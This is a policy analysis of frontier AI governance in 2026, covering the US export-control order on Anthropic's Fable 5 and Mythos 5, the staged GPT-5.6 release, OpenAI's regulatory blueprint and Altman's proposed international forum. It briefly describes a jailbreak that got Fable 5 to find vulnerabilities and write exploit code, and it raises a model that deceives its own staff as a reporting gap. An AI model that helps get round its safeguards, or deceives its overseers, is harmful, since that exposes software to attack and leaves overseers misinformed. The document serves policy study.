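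To this end, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share the inputs to AI and deny them to adversaries. Members would freely trade advanced chips and chipmaking machines with each other. They would jointly tighten export controls, which Amodei credits with much of America's lead over China. He calls two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would also adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that a company could meet one set of standards in many countries. They would defend each other with AI, share its economic benefits and promise not to use it for repression. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with countries that already agree and admit others as they met its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

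*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Yao and Guo, writing from Shanghai, see it as an attempt to win back the Trump administration by adopting its view of China, and note that it fits badly with Anthropic's need to sell worldwide. Both criticisms are about motive or tone, and Amodei could accept much of them without giving up his argument, since he says openly that he wants democracies to outcompete repressive governments.

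The coalition's rules would bind only its members' companies, and the essay proposes no separate agreement on testing with China or any other country outside the coalition. Until those countries joined, the main protection against a dangerous model built there would be the chip controls, which might delay the model but would not make it safer.

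## June and July: Washington restricts Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models

In his essay, Amodei called for tighter export controls to keep advanced chips away from America's adversaries. On 12 June, two days after he published it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to his company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and public access to Fable 5 did not resume until 1 July. By then the government had also persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6.

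### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners for defensive security work. According to CEPA, the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Trump personally authorised the restriction that followed. Before imposing it, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap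 Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday. It forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

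### Applying export law to an AI model

Export controls restrict what American companies can send to particular countries or customers. The Commerce Department runs the main system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

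The department can impose a control by publishing a rule or by sending a private "is informed" letter to a single company. The letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and it takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The department had never used one this broad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

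The order fitted the law badly in at least two ways. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. His letter covered people from every foreign country, including allies, unless they were lawful US residents. He also did not say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Lutnick cited a second power, to place interim controls on emerging technology, which fits a new AI model better.

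The harder question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user gets answers, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A deemed export occurs only when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

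The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering a finished program. Reverse engineering can also reveal how a program works, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

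Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which the two sides disputed. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

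The law is clearest for the weights, since handing them over gives away the whole model. But a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The essay's description is more accurate for the part of the order that mattered most to customers. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the models are "informational materials", a category that sanctions law protects. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

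### The case for acting fast

The administration thought that a powerful public model had a flaw in its safeguards, and that the developer had refused to fix it or take the model down. Waiting would have given attackers time to find the same flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Writing a public rule would have taken much longer.

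Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If these results are right, the ban denied attackers very little, because they could have used the other models.

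Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders reached it too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call from Amazon and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He attributed that assessment to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because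 strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but they make the emergency look smaller than Sacks described.

Officials' worry that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and relied on limiting access to vetted organisations for protection. The ban took a defensive tool away from organisations that were repairing software. The government may have had a separate concern about the foreign partners among them, but the letter did not mention one.

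### Eighteen days of negotiation

Talks began the next day. Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government, while Anthropic sent Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. Over the following two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

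On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff regain access to Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 blocked. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

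Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for official tests. Most of this extended work it was already doing. Anthropic had asked Congress for binding rules, but it accepted these new obligations without any legislation.

Allied governments, which had no part in the dispute, had also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to make sure no supplier could disable an AI system they relied on. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls,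 argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that excessive controls push customers towards foreign alternatives, which may be worse at first but are better than nothing. He adds that loose controls are also dangerous and that a technical fix never lasts.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about twenty companies first

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before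 its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of the three versions, says the company had shared the partners' names with the government. Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by Quartz (2026), that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default, but accepted it because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release.

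CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had attracted scrutiny. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison, since the largest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a software exploitation benchmark. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and parts of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself.

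OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing, and said companies alone decide when to release their models.

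That was formally true, because OpenAI had received a request and could have refused it, but the department had just shown what it could do to a company that refused. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. OpenAI's earlier cooperation suggests that fear of an export ban was not its only motive, though that fear must have made refusal less attractive.

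Because officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a similar model, it is less likely that they were simply punishing Anthropic. People had reason to suspect punishment, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Senator Mark Warner noted that the same administration had weakened other export controls and openly disliked Anthropic. Hostility may still have made officials quicker to use compulsion against Anthropic.

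### No standard, deadline, decision-maker or appeal

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about the Anthropic order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide. A company needs to know most of these things before launching a product, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look them up.

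No published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to trigger action, no developer could release a new model, because none can prevent every jailbreak. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. Similarly, CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a public pass mark.

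Neither company had an end date for its restrictions. Those in Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and in his second he reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. Altman could only tell his staff that he hoped for a public release a couple of weeks after the preview.

It was also unclear who made the decisions. Trump authorised the Anthropic order, Lutnick signed it, and Bessent and Cairncross took part in the calls. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the order, though they might have to approve an ordinary licence. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request, CAISI did the testing and Lutnick wanted everyone's approval. The White House afterwards maintained that no one had given approval.

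Neither company had a clear way to appeal to someone independent. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, but either way it would be dealing with the department that had issued the order. OpenAI was in some ways worse off, because it had agreed to an informal request and so had no order to challenge in court.

Urgency can excuse some of this on the first evening, but it does not explain why the department published no criteria in the next two and a half weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and harmful to global safety. The temporary orders in Anthropic's framework would suit an emergency better, though under its strictest limits the agency could not have acted on a warning from Amazon alone.

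### How far the episode shaped the three plans

In his essay, published before the order, Amodei had already asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic kept the same position after the order. In its statement of 12 June, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. On 30 June it asked for regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer.

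The evidence that the restrictions gave Altman the idea for his plan is circumstantial. He published the plan on 1 July, while the government was still restricting GPT-5.6. Five days earlier, OpenAI had asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases", so the company clearly wanted more predictable treatment by then. But that does not show that the restrictions prompted Altman's plan, which is mainly about international cooperation.

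Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that the crackdown on Anthropic's models was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that regulation needed to become more systematic. But he had already spent months discussing his plan with the administration, other AI companies and European officials, so the crackdown probably did more to draw attention to the plan than to shape it.

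## 2 June to 1 July: Altman's international forum and OpenAI's federal blueprint

Altman's proposals, like Hassabis's, predate the crackdown. OpenAI dated its blueprint for American law 2 June, ten days before the government restricted Anthropic's models. It announced the blueprint online a day later, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). At a lunch on 17 June, Altman described an international forum to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and he expanded on the idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 came after the lunch, so they cannot have prompted his idea.

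In the United States, Altman would require the most capable models to undergo a government test, but their developers could release them whatever the result. Internationally, he would offer access to advanced AI to countries and companies that follow common safety rules.

### Copying state law and then replacing it

Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states first write and refine laws on frontier models, and Congress then adopts what they have agreed on for the whole country. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as templates. Most of the duties it proposes come from these laws, including published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the annual outside audit that only Illinois requires. OpenAI adds a duty to secure the weights of unreleased models and wants developers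 to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Developers would stay liable for severe harms, with no blanket immunity.

Congress would then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on electricity, the environment, AI education and the protection of young people. OpenAI admires the rules in the state safety laws and describes those laws as a foundation and not an endpoint, but once Congress had copied the rules and preempted the laws, only Congress could build on them.

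Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the blueprint provision by provision on 18 June. Her main worry is that Congress could displace state laws before the federal rules can work. Preemption can take effect on the day a law passes, but there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement and no pool of qualified auditors, so the gap could last years.

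OpenAI partly addresses this by asking for preemption only once the "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. But a law can be in place long before an agency can carry it out, and OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI its new responsibilities gradually. The danger is smaller for duties taken from state law, because Congress could copy the definitions and penalties too. Congress could avoid most of the gap by delaying preemption on each subject until the federal rule was working.

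Khan also objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the evaluations, the whistleblower protection and the liability rule all depend on it. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Congress would have an easier job here, because the three states already share a definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's wording on incidents needs more attention. Unlike the state definitions, it covers only incidents "involving deployed models", so a developer might not have to report that a model it used only internally had deceived its staff.

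### A required test without the power to refuse

OpenAI would first make CAISI a permanent agency with its own budget. The director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, and CAISI could hire quickly, use classified computers and draw on the security agencies' knowledge of weapons. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the process for the most capable models would run as follows:

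1. The developer submits the model to CAISI before public release.
2. CAISI tests what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
3. CAISI recommends changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.

If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

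This would still be a considerable change from existing practice, in which developers submitted models to CAISI voluntarily and did not have to make its findings public. If a company released a model despite a published warning, anyone who later sued it could use that as evidence. The test would also come before release, whereas Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model before an outside evaluator had reviewed it.

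OpenAI opposes giving CAISI a veto partly because it believes good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and that developers should stay free to share models with other testers. This is a good argument for having many testers, but an agency could consult a dozen of them and still have the power to stop a release. OpenAI also wants to protect "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive versions and learning from how people use them. A veto could slow that down, though the blueprint's thresholds for when a new version needs another test would limit the delay.

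The third reason, that CAISI is young and has to build up its competence first, supports waiting before giving it a veto. It does not explain why CAISI should still go without one once it becomes what OpenAI calls the world's premier institution for evaluating frontier AI. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. Yet the blueprint leaves companies to decide what to release and when, and those decisions largely set the pace.

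Khan describes the result as a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She thinks publicity and liability are workable for most risks, and that keeping a government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim. She objects to relying on publicity and liability for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic.

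The deadline makes this worse when CAISI is busy. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had the staff to test only one, the other two could be released untested. OpenAI does not say whether the deadline would be paused if a developer was slow to hand over its model. But it has a fair reason to want some deadline, since an understaffed agency could otherwise block every release by doing nothing.

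American merger law deals with the same problem differently. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and can usually complete it after 30 days if they hear nothing. But officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, and they can sue to stop the deal. OpenAI's proposal also makes permission automatic but gives officials neither power. Khan suggests replacing the automatic release with a limited extension, which would remove the most serious part of the problem without giving CAISI a permanent veto.

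How often CAISI missed its deadlines would depend on its funding. Khan reads a draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as implying about $100 million a year. She expects CAISI to be short of experts, not computing power, because AI companies can pay experts far more and testing a model costs much less than training one.

Two other provisions could partly offset this weakness. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that refused testing would lose government customers. This would be one of the easiest parts to enforce because the government already has the authority to choose what it buys. Private organisations certified by CAISI would also regularly assess developers above certain capability thresholds. These assessments would cover models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement,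 which a test before public release would not catch in time.

CAISI would develop the methods for those assessments with the developers, who would also supply many of the measurements. Khan considers this the most lasting source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them. She also questions whether the assessors should be private. Governments certify private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Official assessors could probably start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assessed. She accepts that a mixture of official and private assessors might make sense if the number of models grew quickly.

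### The G7 lunch on 17 June

OpenAI's blueprint has only one paragraph on international cooperation. It suggests that democracies should develop compatible rules and that the existing network of government AI safety institutes should build shared measurement methods. Altman went further two weeks later in Évian-les-Bains, where France was hosting the G7 summit and had invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders.

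Trump attended with Bessent, Lutnick and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Amodei and Hassabis were there, along with executives from Meta, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and several smaller companies. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) records one earlier formal session with executives, when G7 leaders met the heads of internet companies at Deauville in 2011. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), however, calls the 2026 invitation unprecedented.

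The lunch took place five days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the US government's recognition that frontier models were dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

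Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and give countries a place to cooperate. His description did not yet include access to models.

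Reports differ on who proposed keeping China out. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes the call for an American-led coalition to all three companies and likens the idea to "a kind of NATO for AI". But a source told CNBC that the detailed request to exclude China came from Amodei, and *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) names only Amodei and Hassabis as the coalition's sponsors. Altman's published remarks from the lunch don't mention China.

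The leaders promised little. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead on standards, according to CNBC's sources. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump and his officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate those standards. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let chosen foreign countries or companies use restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme resembles the reward Altman added to his plan two weeks later.

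### What Altman proposed in the Financial Times

Altman's article does not specify most of the forum's design. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his call for an American-led body that would set accepted standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. He also wants it to be "a governance mechanism over the labs" that protects them from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

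In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic version printed in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Altman (2026) explains that a country would join the forum by committing to its rules. Companies in that country would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return they would get reliable access to advanced systems. The countries at the G7 summit could start the forum. Altman thinks every country deserves access, and he warns that without global standards the only option left would be strict limits, perhaps with each country acting alone. When he wrote this, the American government was acting alone to impose strict limits on OpenAI's next model.

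The press coverage made the plan sound more definite than it was. SiliconANGLE's reporter summarised it as an argument that no single country should dominate AI, but Altman's stated concern is power in the hands of a few, and he wants one country to lead the forum. The reporter also raised the problem of enforcement, which Altman does not discuss. The article cites aviation safety, financial rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as precedents. Altman proposes no inspectors and no model size at which the rules would begin, and the only penalty he implies is loss of access.

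That penalty would work much better on companies that use AI models than on those that develop them. A bank in Brazil or a hospital group in Japan might accept an audit to keep using the best American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their own, so they would lose little if the forum cut them off from one another's models. Yet the developers are the companies Altman describes as racing. Members could gain more leverage over them by allowing only certified models on their markets, but he doesn't ask members to do this.

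Altman's forum and OpenAI's blueprint also fit together badly. Altman told the G7 leaders that OpenAI, as an American company, would be governed by American law. The forum's standards would therefore bind OpenAI only as far as Congress wrote them into that law, and under the blueprint no American agency could stop a release. If CAISI and the forum both judged a model unsafe, OpenAI could publish their findings and release it anyway. Altman writes, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", but the most important rule in his company's blueprint is a duty to publish.

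The access promised to other countries depends on Washington. After the June order against Anthropic, countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, sought reassurance that they would keep access to frontier models, according to participants in an expert meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues. This shows that governments want access, but they would have less reason to bargain for it if Washington could withdraw it without the forum's agreement. The article gives the forum no say over American export controls.

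### From a licence to a forum

Altman asked for more in 2023. That May he told a Senate committee that a new American agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Later that month he and two colleagues wrote in a company blog post that work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the use of systems above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also wrote that "we have to manage risk to get there", meaning to a far more prosperous future (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

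By July 2024 Altman was writing about rivalry between countries. Fortune (2024) describes an article in which he contrasted "democratic AI" with an authoritarian version and asked the United States and its allies to lead. One model he offered was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses and has no inspectors. He raised the IAEA again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need a similar body to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to changes.

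The domestic demand changed most, from an agency that could withdraw permission to one that could only advise. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. He blamed its failure on the speed of the technology and the fear of slowing innovation. Asking for less may be a realistic response to three years of inaction, but OpenAI also has far more to lose from a delayed release than it did in 2023. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

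### How nuclear safeguards work

Reporters and critics often call this kind of plan an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not turn it into weapons. Its checks became much stronger after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty also supports their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

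The system is a form of bookkeeping. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. For each plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

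The answer would be zero if measurements were exact, but they never are, so the agency needs to know how large a discrepancy matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month.

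Even this bookkeeping has limits. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error alone could be up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. Inspectors also can't use bookkeeping to find material that a country never declared. Iraq was under safeguards when it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that accept them, including the right to visit undeclared sites and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

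The IAEA cannot shut down a plant, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Altman's strongest point from this history is that the IAEA began during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was a founding member, whereas his forum would start with the G7 countries and their guests, without China. The IAEA also does least in the countries that already have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only the civilian sites they choose to inspection. In AI, the corresponding countries are the United States and China, which have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues report from the UN's scientific panel. A body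 that inspected frontier developers would need access in those two countries that the IAEA has never had in the nuclear powers.

### Why a training run is harder to inspect

Some parts of the system have a reasonable equivalent in AI.

| Part of nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent in AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks of plutonium and uranium | A register of advanced chips and large data centres | The same chips do ordinary work |
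| The significant quantity | A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations | Better methods need less computing |
| Weighing and sampling | Records of what the chips computed | Developers could falsify them, and they contain trade secrets |
| Cameras and seals | Monitoring built into chips or data centres | Nobody has an accepted system |
| Surface samples for undeclared work | Satellite images, power use and chip sales | These reveal a data centre but not what it does |
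| Report to the Security Council | Loss of access to models | A developer with its own models loses little |

Counting chips is the most promising place to begin. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a country would struggle to hide one. An inspector could probably tell that a company had enough hardware to train a frontier model.

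It would be much harder to tell whether the company had done so. Plutonium is radioactive and leaves particles behind, but a training run uses electricity and produces heat, like the other work in a data centre. SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see little of what goes on inside. A company might use the same building to train a new model at night and answer customers' questions during the day.

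In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking this. Chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the fingerprints matched. This could catch a developer that lied about a declared run. The method would need chips with trustworthy monitoring, a record of every chip's location, and a way for inspectors to work without learning commercial or military secrets.

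A deeper problem is that bookkeeping works for plutonium because plutonium cannot be copied. If someone steals 8 kg from a store, a count will show that it is missing. Someone can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives and leave the original unchanged, so no count will reveal the theft. The significant quantity is also stable, because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics. A compute threshold has no such physical basis, so an inspector would have to keep revising it. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, so one that was below the threshold last year might no longer be harmless.

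Some international rules need less intrusion. A forum could confirm that a company had submitted a model for testing before release, because the release is public. Auditors inside a willing company can see far more than a satellite can. Verification is difficult for secret training, internal models and countries that stay outside the forum, and a forum meant to prevent racing would have to deal with all three. OpenAI concedes in its blueprint that governments still need methods to check whether others are applying agreed safeguards, and hopes that the network of safety institutes will develop them over time.

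The nuclear bargain of access in return for good behaviour suits AI better than nuclear-style inspections do. It might even work better for AI than for nuclear technology, because access is easier to withdraw. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. An AI company can cut off a customer the same day, unless the model is open-weight. But access is worth less to countries that can download a nearly equivalent Chinese model.

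### Aviation and finance as closer models

Altman's description of members that commit to rules and audit their own companies sounds more like the way civil aviation is regulated. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency established by a 1944 treaty, sets minimum safety standards. Each country certifies its own airlines and aircraft, and other countries accept the certificates if the certification meets those standards. The agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it has no power to ground planes.

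Individual countries enforce the rules. If the FAA finds that another government supervises its airlines badly, those airlines cannot start new routes to the United States. This penalty affects the airlines that are meant to follow the safety rules, whereas losing access to other companies' AI models would not affect a frontier developer. Aviation also had agreed ways to test aircraft and decades of accident reports to learn from, while AI has little of either.

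Altman does not say which financial rules he means. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, supplies two examples in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist, and foreign banks then become wary of dealing with it. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Wheeler dates the committee to after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors set it up in 1974. The rules called Basel III followed the crisis.)

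The Financial Action Task Force is probably the best precedent for the forum. A few rich countries started it without a treaty, and more than 200 jurisdictions now accept its standards, even those that had no part in writing them, because they need access to the world's banks. The system depends on that access having no good substitute, and Chinese AI models are a better substitute for American ones than any alternative to the main banking system has been.

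### Who would make the rules

Wheeler wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if civil society and governments help write the standards and the standards are enforceable, because he regards a voluntary standard as only a suggestion. He was responding to the proposals at the lunch. Altman's article partly meets the first condition by including governments and independent experts, but it does not make the standards enforceable against developers. Wheeler also wants standards for competition, such as fair access to computing power, which none of Altman's three functions covers. Adding them might make the forum more useful to the public, but it would give the largest companies more reasons to resist it.

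Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, accept that an American-led forum would be better than every country improvising alone (Chesterman and Hall, 2026, *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*). But they argue that AI will change schools, hospitals and jobs in countries that build no frontier models, so those countries should help to govern it. They find it striking that Altman never mentions the UN, though its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was about to open in Geneva. Altman took his call for global standards to the UN Security Council in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

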